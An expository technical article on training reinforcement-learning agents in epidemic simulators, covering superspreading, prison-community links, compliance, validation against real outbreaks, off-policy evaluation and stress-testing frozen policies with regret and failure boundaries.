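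In the two-group example, if the 20 per cent were six times as infectious as the rest but had ordinary contact rates, and R0 were still 2.5, the herd immunity threshold would be 60 per cent instead of 26. Immunising that 20 per cent would lower R to 1.0 instead of 0.25. It might also be impossible to identify them in advance. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz point out in a separate review that the superspreaders in the 2003 SARS epidemic had no obvious attributes in common that would have allowed this. An agent that can vaccinate "superspreaders" in its simulator may therefore be using an action that no health ministry can take.

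Transmission trees and case counts can help to check the simulated variation in how many people each case infects. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* collects records of who infected whom, so a reviewer can count the cases that infected nobody. The raw share of these cases will be too high, though, because contact tracers miss some infections. In *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2 in the USA*, Pozderac and Skinner (2021) instead used differences in early growth between subpopulations to estimate that the most infectious 10 per cent of people caused over 81 per cent of new cases. Their method needs only case counts, but local differences in testing or behaviour can also make growth rates differ.

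### Prisons and the communities around them

Institutions can keep an epidemic going in a region where it would otherwise shrink. For example, a community's measures might hold R at 0.9 while each case in a nearby prison infects three other prisoners and, through staff and releases, an average of 0.1 people outside. If 1,000 prisoners catch the disease, they infect 100 people in the community. Each of those people starts a chain averaging 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 infections, so the prison outbreak causes about 1,000 infections outside. A simulator that pools prisoners with a much larger community has an R close to 0.9, and an agent trained in it learns to rely on the community's measures alone.

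*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of Epidemics on Networks of Communities and Correctional Facilities*, a 2025 Stanford study led by Christopher Weyant, trained an agent to control epidemics in a simulated network of communities and prisons. Weyant's group had earlier modelled how respiratory infections enter and leave prisons (Weyant, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Dynamics of Respiratory Infectious Diseases in Incarcerated and Free-Living Populations*). The new simulator includes chance events and has two versions. One represents California in the first phase of Covid-19, using estimates of community infections, state prison records and mobile-phone mobility data. The other is a small illustrative network.

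For each community and prison, the agent sets the intensity of screening, which finds and isolates cases, and of general measures such as masks and distancing. Its reward counts averted infections and subtracts a cost that is not proportional to the intensity of the measures. The study compared the agent with rules like those that authorities mostly used during the pandemic. The comparison also included controlling every site and controlling none, according to Stanford's *AI beats traditional methods in prison–community disease control*.

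The agent prevented almost as many infections as controlling every site, with far less testing and much milder general measures. It concentrated testing on threatened places before their outbreaks began, so that early detection left time for other measures. It also used different characteristics to set priorities in communities and in prisons. A one-population simulator could not have produced these results because it has no separate places to prioritise.

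The study reports that the agent "robustly outperformed" the alternatives, and Stanford mentions sensitivity analyses that extend the approach to other respiratory diseases. Good results in those analyses support the training method if the researchers retrained the agent each time they changed a parameter, and support the trained policy if they kept it fixed while changing the disease. Before using the policy, California would need results from tests that kept it fixed, and would also need to know what happens when the mobility data are wrong about the links between prisons and towns.

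Links between ordinary districts can matter too. *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control* (2020) divided Great Britain into 379 districts in a model of pandemic influenza, and trained an agent to control 11 closely connected ones together. The experiment showed that coordinating districts can be an advantage, which an agent trained on one isolated district cannot learn.

### Behaviour as part of the structure

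Most training simulators give each measure a fixed effect, but the real effect depends on what people are already doing, how long they have been doing it, and who takes part.

People often reduce contact before any order, as Casella's figures for France suggest. Suppose fear of rising deaths has already cut transmission by 40 per cent, so that an R0 of 2.5 becomes an Rt of 1.5. The government then imposes a lockdown that leaves 40 per cent of normal transmission. A simulator that multiplies the two effects gives an Rt of 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. But a lockdown cannot remove contacts that people have already given up. If it only replaces their own caution, Rt is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 and infections stay level.

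Reopening has the opposite problem. Deaths are low by then and people are less afraid, so Rt may return to 2.5 even though a simulator that holds people's caution constant predicts 1.5. An agent trained in that simulator will reopen too readily.

People also tire of rules. A lockdown that removes 70 per cent of transmission at first and loses a tenth of its remaining effect each month has this course when R0 is 2.5:

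| Month | Transmission removed | Rt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 57% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 51% | 1.22 |

The lockdown stops shrinking the epidemic in the third month. An agent trained with a constant 70 per cent would not learn that it has only two months to bring infections down, and might use up people's patience while cases were still few.

Average compliance can also mislead. Suppose a government asks the two-group population to halve its activity, and nobody replaces missed contacts. If only the low-contact 80 per cent comply, R falls from 2.5 to just 2.3. If only the high-contact 20 per cent comply, it falls to 0.8. In Mai and colleagues' mask formula, transmission falls in proportion to the number of people who comply. A similar formula here would give an R of 1.5 for 80 per cent compliance.

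Fitting a simulator to past waves doesn't separate these effects. *A dynamic approach to support outbreak management using reinforcement learning* (2024) trained an agent on four linked Japanese regions and tested it in simulations matched to five real waves. The simulator matched those waves by reducing transmission once the number of exposed people reached a limit. That reduction represents government restrictions, vaccination and voluntary caution together. The data don't show how much of it would have remained if the agent's measures had replaced the government's.

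### Training with uncertain orders and data

One response is to make the effect of each order uncertain during training. *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues, 2025) does this in an agent-based simulator of 1,000 people who decide for themselves whether to go to work, shop or wear a mask. Once a week, the learning agent sets the start and length of a lockdown and of vaccination drives for three age groups. It observes mild infections, hospital cases and the number of households short of supplies.

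Gaur and colleagues trained two actor-critic algorithms, each in four versions: one with precise data and orders that people follow exactly, one with orders that people do not follow exactly, one with imprecise data, and one with both kinds of uncertainty. They repeated the comparison with different supplies of high-quality masks. The table shows, for one algorithm, TD3, the percentage of test sequences that ended in the best state, with under 5 per cent of people mildly ill, under 5 per cent in hospital and under 5 per cent of households in severe financial trouble.

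| Training version | Good masks for 80% of people | Good masks for 10% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact orders and data | 35% | 72% |
| Uncertain orders | 0% | 80% |
| Uncertain data | 0% | 0% |
| Both uncertain | 100% | 76% |

Training with uncertain orders performed worst when masks were plentiful and best when they were scarce. This is odd because more good masks should make the epidemic easier to control. Differences between training runs could explain the pattern just as well as the mask supply does, so the results don't show that any version is generally safer.

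Gaur and colleagues' overall ranking adds to the doubt because it combines test results with training rewards and the share of possible situations each algorithm had explored. With plentiful masks, the exact version of TD3 ranked first, although the version with both uncertainties did better on both test measures. A government would care about the test results. It would also want to see all four versions run under the same imperfect compliance, but Gaur and colleagues do not report that comparison.

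*Neetyabhas* (2026), a framework for optimising policy in agent-based models, separates uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. In a large city, chance differences in who complies nearly cancel out, so most of the uncertainty about compliance comes from not knowing the average rate. If full compliance would remove 90 per cent of transmission and R0 is 2.5, Rt is 0.93 when 70 per cent of people comply and 1.38 when 50 per cent do. An agent trained with small random variation around 70 per cent has therefore not been trained for an epidemic in which only 50 per cent comply.

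### How much detail a decision needs

Every added group gives the modeller more values to estimate. Six age groups need 21 separate contact rates, even if contacts between two groups are the same in both directions. Splitting each age group into three activity levels raises this to 171, unless the modeller assumes, as Britton and colleagues did, that activity multiplies all of a person's contacts by the same factor. Early outbreak data can't determine so many values, and may not determine even two. When *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated R0 and k together, the 95 per cent interval for R0 ran from 1.4 to 12.

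Adding detail also leaves less computing power for the rest of the simulator. *A dynamic approach to support outbreak management using reinforcement learning* modelled movement within and between its four regions, but computing limits restricted it to 500 simulated people to represent more than 29 million. A realistic fatality rate of 2 per cent would have produced too few deaths to learn from, so the researchers raised it to 20 per cent. The trained agent cut the peak of the simulated fifth wave from 165 cases to 35, but it had learned to balance infections against the economy for a disease ten times as deadly as the one the researchers wanted to model.

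The simple model is adequate for some decisions. At the start of an outbreak, cutting every kind of contact by 60 per cent lowers R from 2.5 to 1.0 both in the two-group population and with equal mixing, so adding groups to the model would not change the answer to whether that lockdown is strict enough.

| What the agent decides | What the simulator needs |
|---|---|
| How strict a uniform early lockdown should be | Equal mixing is enough if R0 is right and the measure affects all contacts equally |
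| Whether to close schools | Age groups and households |
| Whom to vaccinate first | Groups that the authority can identify, with their contact rates |
| Where to send tests | Regions and institutions, and the movement between them |
| How to respond to the first few cases | Chance events, with a range of values for k |
| How long to keep restrictions, and when to lift them | Unequal contact, fading compliance and voluntary caution |

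A reviewer who doubts whether an extra group matters can add it without knowing its exact contact rate. In the two-group example, the reviewer raises the high-contact group's rate in steps from 1 to 3, lowers the other group's rate to keep the mean at 1, and refits transmission each time to keep R0 at 2.5. Over these steps, the herd immunity threshold falls from 60 to 26 per cent. If the policy reopens safely at every step, the reopening decision doesn't require more precise contact rates. If it fails at some steps, the rates need to be measured before anyone relies on the policy. Running the policy in an agent-based model tests many such differences at once, but makes it harder to tell which one caused a failure.

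## Comparing the simulator and the policy with real outbreaks

A simulator can closely match the records of an outbreak and still be wrong about the effect of every measure an agent can choose. Suppose a country with an R0 of 2.5 closes its schools and bars on the same day, and Rt falls to 0.9. In simulator A, closing schools removes 50 per cent of transmission, and closing bars removes 28 per cent of what remains. In simulator B, closing schools removes 10 per cent, and closing bars removes 60 per cent of what remains. Both simulators give an Rt of 0.9, so they fit the recorded curve equally well.

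An agent trained in A would reopen the bars first. Rt would then be 1.25 if A is right, but 2.25 if B is right. With a latent period of three days and an infectious period of five, four weeks of steady growth would multiply infections by 2.3 under A and by 34 under B.

Simulators A and B make different predictions only when a government changes school closures or bar closures without changing the other. If schools reopen and bars stay closed, A predicts an 11-fold rise in infections over four weeks, and B predicts no rise. Continuing to test their predictions while everything stays closed would not distinguish the two simulators, and neither would data from a neighbouring country that also closed schools and bars together.

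| Check, from weakest to strongest | Errors it can reveal | Errors that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a past curve | Programming mistakes; missing processes that no parameter values can make up for | Errors that cancel out; wrong effects of measures |
| Predict weeks left out of the fit | Overfitting; rates that drift over time | Wrong effects of measures that did not change in those weeks |
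| Predict another place or wave | Values that hold only for one population or variant | Wrong effects of measures that came in the same combination both times |
| Predict the effect of a changed measure | A wrong effect for that measure | Wrong effects of other measures, or of the same one in other conditions |

Modellers can make any of these checks too easy. If they leave out weeks from the middle of a curve, a model can pass by interpolating between the weeks on either side, so the omitted weeks should come last. If they re-estimate the effect of every measure in the second country, they learn only that the equations are flexible enough to fit its data. Cumulative counts also make a model look more accurate than it is. If a country has had 100,000 cases and records 5,000 more this week, a model that predicts no new cases is wrong by less than 5 per cent on the cumulative total.

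### What published studies have checked

Bolshov and Chumachenko reviewed 13 studies in which deep reinforcement learning chose public-health restrictions, and recorded how researchers had calibrated and validated the simulators. They searched four databases in December 2025 for peer-reviewed studies and found ten that qualified among 512 records. They found the other three in reference lists.

Their calibration methods ranged from copying values from the medical literature to formal statistical fitting. One study, on an artificial network, did no calibration. The table groups the 13 studies by the strongest validation the review lists for each.

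| Strongest validation listed | Studies |
|---|---|
| Predicting data left out of the fit | 2 |
| Reproducing a past outbreak or its timing | 7 |
| Agreeing with another epidemic model | 2 |
| Matching the simulated population to census and mobility data | 1 |
| Inspecting an uncontrolled epidemic on the artificial network | 1 |

One of the two studies that predicted unseen data used four Canadian provinces. The other used six Chinese cities and had an average error of 18 per cent in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model without part of the data and then predicts that part. Some of the seven reproductions were easy to achieve. Kompella and colleagues, for instance, chose parameters so that deaths and critical cases took as long to peak as they did in Sweden, but many different epidemics could have the same timing. The review lists no study that predicted the effect of changing a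 control measure and compared the prediction with the outcome.

Bolshov and Chumachenko say that the studies show "strong generalization and robustness", but they conclude that few studies assess robustness to shifts in the data or "verify transferability beyond the simulated setting". Their claim of strong generalization rests mainly on tests that changed parameters or population size inside a simulator. They also say that learned policies beat simple rules and real government strategies in all the studies, but the artificial-network study compared its agents only with untrained agents.

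The review did not grade the quality of the studies. Its search required terms such as "agent-based modeling", so it probably missed many studies that used only compartmental models, and the proportions in the table may not hold for those.

### Replaying England's epidemic

Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, used real data more extensively than most of these studies. Their simulator has 14 compartments and extends the SEIR model with vaccination, intensive care and chance events. The government chooses among four levels of intervention, from none to full lockdown, each with its own transmission rate. The researchers estimated these four rates from the daily number of Covid-19 patients in English intensive-care units.

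The validation run used the measures that the government took over 300 days from August 2020 and the real vaccination figures. The average simulated curve closely followed the peaks and troughs in the intensive-care records, and the paper calls the simulator reliable for evaluating policies. But the transmission rates were fitted to the same 300 days, so the run shows a fit to a past curve. The fit is fairly demanding, because the simulator had only four rates to match the 20 changes of government policy that the paper counts.

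The printed parameters show that a model can fit the data well and still contain a large error. In the model, an unvaccinated infectious person has a 9.5 per cent chance each day of entering intensive care and a 9.2 per cent chance of recovering, so about half of those infected would need intensive care, far more than the real share. Patients stay in intensive care for ten days on average, so a steady 3,000 patients would imply about 600 new infections a day. If 1 per cent of infected people needed intensive care, the same number of patients would imply 30,000 new infections a day.

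Over 300 days at that level, about 0.3 per cent of the simulated population would catch the disease in the first case and 13 per cent in the second. With the printed value, almost nobody in the simulator would gain immunity through infection, so the fitted effect of the government's measures would include any slowdown that immunity had caused. The program may use a different value from the one in print, but the intensive-care curve alone could not show which value was right.

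Iannucci and colleagues then replace the government's decisions with those of two planners. Every ten days, a statistical filter re-estimates the four transmission rates from the intensive-care data so far. Each planner then simulates the next 100 days many times, using 25 plausible sets of rates, and picks a level. One planner searches for the best three thresholds of intensive-care use for tightening measures. The other uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each level for each of 200 bands of intensive-care use.

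Intensive-care use was substantially lower under both planners than in the historical record. When restrictions were penalized more heavily, the planners avoided strict measures and allowed more patients, and Q-learning achieved a higher reward than the threshold rule.

These scores also came from the fitted simulator. The real patient counts no longer apply once a planner departs from the government's choices, so Iannucci and colleagues simulated new counts using transmission rates fitted to the full record. The planners used the same equations to forecast, so they faced uncertainty about the four rates but never a process missing from their equations.

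The replay cannot fill this gap, because it tests the simulator only on the sequence of measures that England used. Scoring a policy that locks down earlier requires an estimate of what a lockdown would have done in weeks without one, and the simulator uses the effect estimated from other weeks. Its transmission rates depend only on the level of measures, so they do not change with the spread of the more transmissible Alpha variant through England that winter. Suppose the records for a relaxed level come mostly from before Alpha and give a reproduction number of 1.5. A variant that spreads 40 per cent more easily would raise this to 2.1, before any effect of vaccination, but the simulator would still use 1.5 to score a policy that relaxed measures in early spring.

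### Comparing a policy with a government

Comparisons between an agent and a government would be unfair even in a perfect simulator, because the agent may have information that the government lacked. In *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted Covasim, an agent-based model, to cumulative cases and deaths in the United Kingdom from 21 January to 20 May 2020 by adjusting the initial number of infections and the transmission rate. They write that the match "strongly proves" the model's effectiveness. They then trained reinforcement-learning agents in the fitted model. The best policy held total infections to about 300,000, compared with 2.9 million under the simulated British measures.

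Much of that difference comes from timing. The learned policy brought Rt below 1 at the end of February, a month before the real measures did. But the simulator's transmission rate came from data up to 20 May, and one of the agents needed almost 2,800 simulated outbreaks before its results settled. The government had to act without the later data and couldn't practise on repeated outbreaks. Testing a fixed plan that locked down on the same February date would show how much of the benefit came from knowing when to start.

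Iannucci and colleagues limited this advantage by starting the planners with transmission rates estimated only from March to August 2020. But they chose the latent and infectious periods using data from after August, so the planners still relied on some later information. The algorithms as printed also take the vaccination figures for all 300 days as input. If the planners use those figures when they look ahead, a plan made in autumn 2020 already accounts for a vaccination campaign that began in December.

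Governments also pursue aims that the reward leaves out, or value the same aims differently. For Iannucci and colleagues, the daily penalty for a full lockdown rises by 800 points with each consecutive day, before weighting. Thirty days in a row add up to 372,000 points, while three separate ten-day lockdowns add up to 132,000. The planners chose measures to minimise this penalty and the government did not, but both were scored with the same formula.

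Iannucci and colleagues conclude that measures should have started slightly earlier and that strict ones should have ended somewhat earlier. The conclusion about ending strict measures may partly reflect the reward formula, which penalises long lockdowns. They acknowledge that their choice of reward favours their policies, and that real authorities may have wanted smoother changes between levels. Abdollahi and colleagues' comparison has the opposite fault, since their reward did not penalise restrictions.

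A reviewer can reduce this problem by asking for separate figures for deaths, intensive-care use and days at each level. If the policy does better on all of them, the result does not depend on how the reward weights them, although it still depends on the simulator.

### How well models predict unseen weeks

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub was a harder test of epidemic models than a replay, because teams submitted their projections before the outcomes were known. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 3 to 12 months ahead, mostly with compartmental models. Each round had four scenarios, which specified conditions such as vaccine uptake or the properties of a new variant.

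Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, evaluated the 14 rounds of projections released between February 2021 and November 2022. A projection can fail because its scenario did not happen or because the model was wrong. To isolate the second cause, they judged the models on the 31 per cent of scenario-weeks whose assumptions were closest to reality. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios did not include ended the period of close match, after 22 weeks on average.

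| Result in those weeks | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the combined models' 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside the median single model's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Combined models' error relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Combined models' error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The error score penalises both missed outcomes and needlessly wide ranges. A value below 1 means the combined models did better than the alternative. They clearly beat the assumption that current levels would continue, but did worse than four-week forecasts, which could draw on more recent data for most of the period.

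The result for single models matters most here, because an agent usually trains in one simulator. A typical model's 95 per cent range should have missed one outcome in 20 but missed more than half. If an agent trained on outbreaks drawn from such a range, many real outbreaks would fall outside what it had trained on.

The projections were weakest at anticipating rises, when a policy's response matters most. The combined models' central projection correctly predicted whether numbers would rise, fall or stay level 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. It correctly predicted only 24 per cent of rises and projected a fall for almost as many of them. The models also missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, although the scenarios had covered most later estimates of how easily Delta spread. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster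 than expected, that Delta's timing differed from earlier variants', and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low.

In 18 of 42 comparisons, the weeks and scenarios with assumptions closest to reality did not produce the best projections, so some models made accurate projections despite incorrect assumptions.

The Hub's early rounds included scenarios with different levels of restrictions. Howerton and colleagues could not evaluate the assumptions about restrictions because they found no sufficiently detailed data on how well the restrictions worked or how closely people followed them. They also did not test whether the models correctly predicted the difference in outcomes with and without an intervention, which they point out is what matters to someone deciding whether to intervene.

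### Predicting the effect of a changed measure

To check a predicted effect, a modeller must first establish the real effect. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a rapid review of evidence from four countries, explains that this is difficult because governments introduced measures in response to case numbers, combined them in many ways and enforced them unevenly. Researchers could not assign most measures other than masks to people at random.

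The estimated effect of a measure can therefore depend on the method of analysis. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to data from the United States and got quite different estimates. Methods without a comparison group tended to give larger effects than difference-in-differences, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily. Difference-in-differences takes the change in places that adopted a measure and subtracts the change over the same period in places that did not, which removes any change common to both.

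Even a careful estimate of an intervention's effect may be too imprecise to show whether the intervention is enough. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* estimated that night-time curfews in Europe's second wave cut transmission by 13 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 20. If Rt is 1.1 without a curfew, a 13 per cent cut lowers it to 0.96 and the epidemic shrinks. A 6 per cent cut lowers it only to 1.03, and the epidemic keeps growing. An agent trained in a simulator that contains only the 13 per cent figure learns to treat the curfew as sufficient.

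The same study reran its analysis under 86 conditions and warned against basing policy on estimates that depend heavily on modelling assumptions. A modeller may struggle to find even a range, because the rapid review *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* found that many modelling studies gave no numerical effects with confidence intervals.

Estimating the effect of each measure is harder than estimating their joint effect. Brauner and colleagues, in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, needed data from 41 countries to separate the effects for the first wave. They found that closing schools and universities, closing high-exposure businesses and limiting gatherings to fewer than ten people each did more than stay-at-home orders. Because immunity, new variants and the seasons also affect the results over longer periods,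 Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, estimated the effect of whole sets of measures. A simulator that relies on such an estimate should offer the agent the same sets, because the data do not support separate estimates for closing schools and closing bars.

The most useful tests come from places that changed one measure while similar places did not. Suppose some regions reopen schools in September and others wait until October. The modeller fits the simulator to data from before September, fixes its parameters and predicts the difference between the two groups. If bars stay closed everywhere, simulator A from the opening example predicts that over four weeks infections will grow 11-fold in the early group and shrink by 30 per cent in the late group, leaving the early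 group with about 16 times as many. Simulator B predicts only about 1.4 times as many. Changes in voluntary caution largely cancel out if they are the same in both groups. Families who travel between the regions, or regions that wait because their outbreaks are worse, would still distort the result.

A correct prediction is evidence that the simulator is right about the effect of reopening schools in those conditions, but only weak evidence that it is right about closing bars, or about reopening schools after a more transmissible variant has arrived. A reviewer should therefore start with the measures that the policy uses most. Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) report in *How does policy modelling work in practice?* that there is still no international standard for how modelled evidence should guide policy in a health crisis, so the reviewer will have to decide in advance what counts as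 a pass.

### Estimating a policy's value from past decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how well a new policy would have done. In its basic form, it needs no simulator. It works best with many short, separate records, such as a website's choices of which advert to show each visitor.

Suppose 100 districts each toss a coin to decide whether to close schools, and the new policy would always close them. About 50 districts did what the policy would have done. Each had a one-in-two chance of doing so, so each counts double, and the other districts count zero. The weighted average over all 100 estimates the policy's value. With two decisions in a row, about 25 districts match and each counts four times. In general:

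estimated value = average over records of (weight × total reward)

weight = product over all decisions of (chance that the new policy takes the recorded action)/(chance that the old policy took it)

If each district tossed a coin 30 times to decide whether to close schools, only about one district in a billion would match a policy that always closes them. Iannucci and colleagues' planners choose among four levels 30 times, which allows about 10^18 sequences, while England provides only one record. If a planner with a fixed rule disagrees with the government even once, that record gets a weight of zero and provides no information about the planner's value.

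Adding countries helps less than it might seem. If a policy has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing with the government on each decision, it will match all 30 decisions in about one epidemic out of 800. Brauner and colleagues' data covered 41 countries, and their epidemics were not independent, since the same virus spread between countries and governments watched what their neighbours did.

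Governments also don't make lockdown decisions at random. If a government always locks down once hospitals reach a certain level, the records contain no case of it staying open at that level, and the formula would have to divide by zero to evaluate a policy of staying open. The method also needs a record of everything that influenced the decision. If ministers locked down after a private warning from hospitals, the data would show lockdowns followed by unexpectedly bad weeks, and an analyst who didn't know about the warning would underestimate how well lockdowns work.

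Matches are more common over shorter periods. A policy that agrees with 80 per cent of decisions matches three in a row about half the time. But three decisions cover only 30 days in Iannucci and colleagues' set-up, and the latent period alone averages about ten days in their simulator. Much of a lockdown's effect on intensive care would come after those 30 days, as would any second wave after reopening.

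A related test by Iannucci and colleagues shows how little an algorithm can learn from one epidemic. They used a version of Q-learning that learned only from the outcomes of its own decisions, without simulating ahead. It had to estimate 800 values, one for each combination of 200 intensive-care bands and four levels, but received only 30 updates. It reacted late, and intensive-care use rose above the historical peak.

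Some off-policy evaluation methods use a simulator to fill gaps in the records of past outbreaks, and use the records to correct the simulator. The correction works only where governments took the actions the policy would take, so elsewhere the estimate keeps the simulator's errors. Past records are better suited to a narrower question, such as whether districts that closed schools a week earlier had fewer hospital admissions a month later than similar districts that waited.

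## Testing a frozen policy in simulators it was not trained in

An agent trained on a disease with an R0 of 2.5 can learn to rely on a 60 per cent cut in transmission, as in the earlier example. Suppose the agent can also choose a 75 per cent cut, and a researcher wants to know what happens if R0 is 3.5.

If the researcher retrains the agent at 3.5, it switches from 60 to 75 per cent and holds Rt at 0.875. The original agent, if frozen (run at 3.5 without further learning), stays at 60 per cent, so Rt is 1.4 and infections grow.

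Testing a frozen policy shows what happens if a government adopts it and R0 then differs from the value used in training, whereas retraining shows whether the learning method can find a good policy once someone supplies the right R0. Researchers may call either one a sensitivity analysis, so a reviewer has to check which they did.

### Running the test

Everything that would stay fixed in a real outbreak should be frozen, including the network's weights and the constants that scale its inputs. A recurrent network's memory can still update, as it would in real use. The tester should freeze several agents from separate training runs, because agents that behave alike in the training simulator may behave differently elsewhere, where training did not constrain their behavior.

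The tester then moves one parameter at a time away from its training value until the policy fails. This shows which parameters matter most, but it misses errors that cause failure only in combination. Suppose a policy uses the 75 per cent level. If R0 is 3.5 instead of 2.5, Rt is 0.875. If R0 is 2.5 but the measure removes only 68 per cent of transmission, Rt is 0.8. The policy passes both tests, but with both errors at once Rt is 1.12.

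Testing every combination takes a lot of computing, because six parameters with five values each give 15,625 combinations. In *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control*, Libin, Moonens and colleagues report that their model of Great Britain runs about two epidemics per second on a laptop, so running 100 random epidemics for each combination would take nine days. Latin hypercube sampling can cover the same ranges with 1,000 combinations, which would take about 14 hours at 100 epidemics each. It divides each parameter's range into 1,000 slices, uses every slice once, and matches the slices of different parameters at random. The tester should leave out combinations that contradict what is already known, such as the outbreak's early growth rate.

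Even a well-spread sample can miss a narrow region where the policy fails. Suppose a policy moves from a 60 to a 75 per cent cut in transmission only when infections double within two weeks, and the disease has a latent period of three days and an infectious period of five. At an R0 of 2.0, infections shrink, and at 4.0 they double in about ten days, so the policy tightens and the growth stops. A tester who tried only these two ends of the range would approve the policy. But at 3.5, infections double in about 15 days, so the policy never tightens and infections grow 16-fold in 60 days.

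The last step is therefore to search for the worst plausible case. The tester can start from the sampled parameters that gave the worst results and change them in small steps, keeping each change that makes the result worse. The search needs limits on which parameter values are plausible, or it will find the most contagious disease the simulator can represent.

### Regret and the worst outcomes

A poor result may mean that the policy is bad or that the disease is hard to control. Regret separates the two because it measures how much worse a policy does in a given simulator than the best policy available there. Searching for the simulators with the largest regret, instead of the most infections, finds cases where a better policy would have helped.

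In the table below, a government facing a steady 1,000 new infections a day chooses a level of restrictions for the next 60 days. The cost is the number of infections, plus 50,000 for the extra disruption if the government uses the 75 per cent level throughout. The last column is for a rule that starts at 60 per cent and moves to 75 per cent on day 20 if infections are rising. The latent and infectious periods are again three and five days, and almost everyone is still susceptible. All costs are in thousands.

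| Real R0 | Cost at 60% | Cost at 75% | Regret of staying at 60% | Regret of staying at 75% | Regret of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 25 | 58 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 60 | 63 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 154 | 71 | 83 | 0 | 21 |
| 3.5 | 418 | 85 | 333 | 0 | 58 |
| 4.0 | 1,158 | 110 | 1,048 | 0 | 137 |

An agent trained at an R0 of 2.5 correctly picks the 60 per cent level, which saves the equivalent of 3,000 infections at that R0. If the true R0 is 4.0, the same choice results in a loss equivalent to more than a million infections. The simple rule matches the agent at an R0 of 2.5 and does far better at higher values.

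The table measures regret against the better of the two constant levels. A schedule that switched between them might do better, so the true regret could be higher. In a larger problem, the tester has to estimate the best policy by retraining an agent in each test world, then compare the frozen policy with that agent. If the retrained agent falls short of the best policy, the estimated regret will be too small.

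For small problems, a computer can check every schedule. Libin and colleagues did this for school closures in single districts, where a 25-week epidemic with at most six weeks of closure allows 245,506 schedules. They removed random events from the model for this search, so the result approximates the best policy in the random version.

As with superspreading diseases, the average result can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose 95 of 100 test outbreaks have an R0 of 2.0 and five have an R0 of 3.0. Staying at 60 per cent costs 32,000 on average and staying at 75 per cent costs 59,000, so the milder level looks better. But in the worst five outbreaks, the milder level costs 154,000 and the stricter one 71,000. A tester should report the average over the worst 5 per cent of outbreaks as well as the overall average, and let the government decide how much extra average cost it would accept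 to reduce the losses in the worst outbreaks.

### The failure boundary

The failure boundary is the set of parameter values at which a policy stops meeting a standard fixed in advance, such as keeping intensive care within capacity. Iannucci and colleagues built such a limit into their reward, with a penalty of a million points if intensive care exceeded 5,000 beds.

A policy that always uses the 60 per cent level fails to stop infections growing if R0 is above 2.5. If the real effect of the measure is also uncertain, this boundary becomes a curve. The policy fails above an R0 of 2.2 if the measure removes 55 per cent of transmission, and above 2.9 if it removes 65 per cent.

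The R0 above which a policy fails is more useful than the share of tests it passes, because that share depends on the range the tester chose. For example, a policy that fails above an R0 of 2.5 passes every test between 1.5 and 2.5, but only half of those spread evenly between 1.5 and 3.5. The failure threshold doesn't depend on the range tested, and a health ministry can compare it with each new estimate of R0.

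The ministry also needs to know the boundary of a simple alternative policy. Mai and colleagues compared their agents with a lax policy, an aggressive one and a random one, none of which a competent government would choose as its best option. Iannucci and colleagues used a more demanding comparison because they tuned their threshold rule by searching a grid of intensive-care thresholds between 10 and 8,000 patients.

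To keep the comparison fair, the tester should tune the rule in the simulator that trained the agent and then freeze it too. If the learned policy performs better at the training values but the rule works over a much wider range of values, the rule may be the better choice for a new disease.

### What published tests changed

Libin and colleagues retrained their policy for each setting. They used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to decide each week whether to close schools during an influenza pandemic. They trained five new agents in each of 60 settings, which combined ten British districts with different age structures, R0 values of 1.8 and 2.4, and budgets of two, four and six weeks of closure. The learned policies matched the results of the exhaustive search in every setting.

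Only PPO's hyperparameters, tuned in Greenwich at an R0 of 1.8, were carried from one setting to another. The results are good evidence that PPO can solve the problem without fresh tuning, but they don't show how an agent trained at 1.8 would handle an outbreak at 2.4.

The difference could be large, because infections in their model double about every 2.8 days at an R0 of 1.8 and every 1.7 days at 2.4. A thousandfold rise takes 28 days at 1.8 and 17 at 2.4, so a school closure timed for the slower epidemic would come about 11 days late in the faster one. The agents observe the number of people in each health state, so they might close schools earlier when infections rise faster. Running the agents trained at 1.8 in the 2.4 simulator would show whether they do, and the exhaustive search already provides the benchmark for measuring their regret.

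Bolshov and Chumachenko list four other studies that varied R0, but their table of sensitivity analyses does not separate retrained agents from frozen ones. One of the four, by Wan and colleagues, uses a method that keeps updating during the outbreak, so it is not a test of a frozen policy. The other three could be tests of either kind:

- Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *PaCAR*, drew R0 from a uniform distribution. If they drew it only during testing, they tested the policy on new outbreaks. If they also drew it during training, the agent had already practised on such outbreaks.
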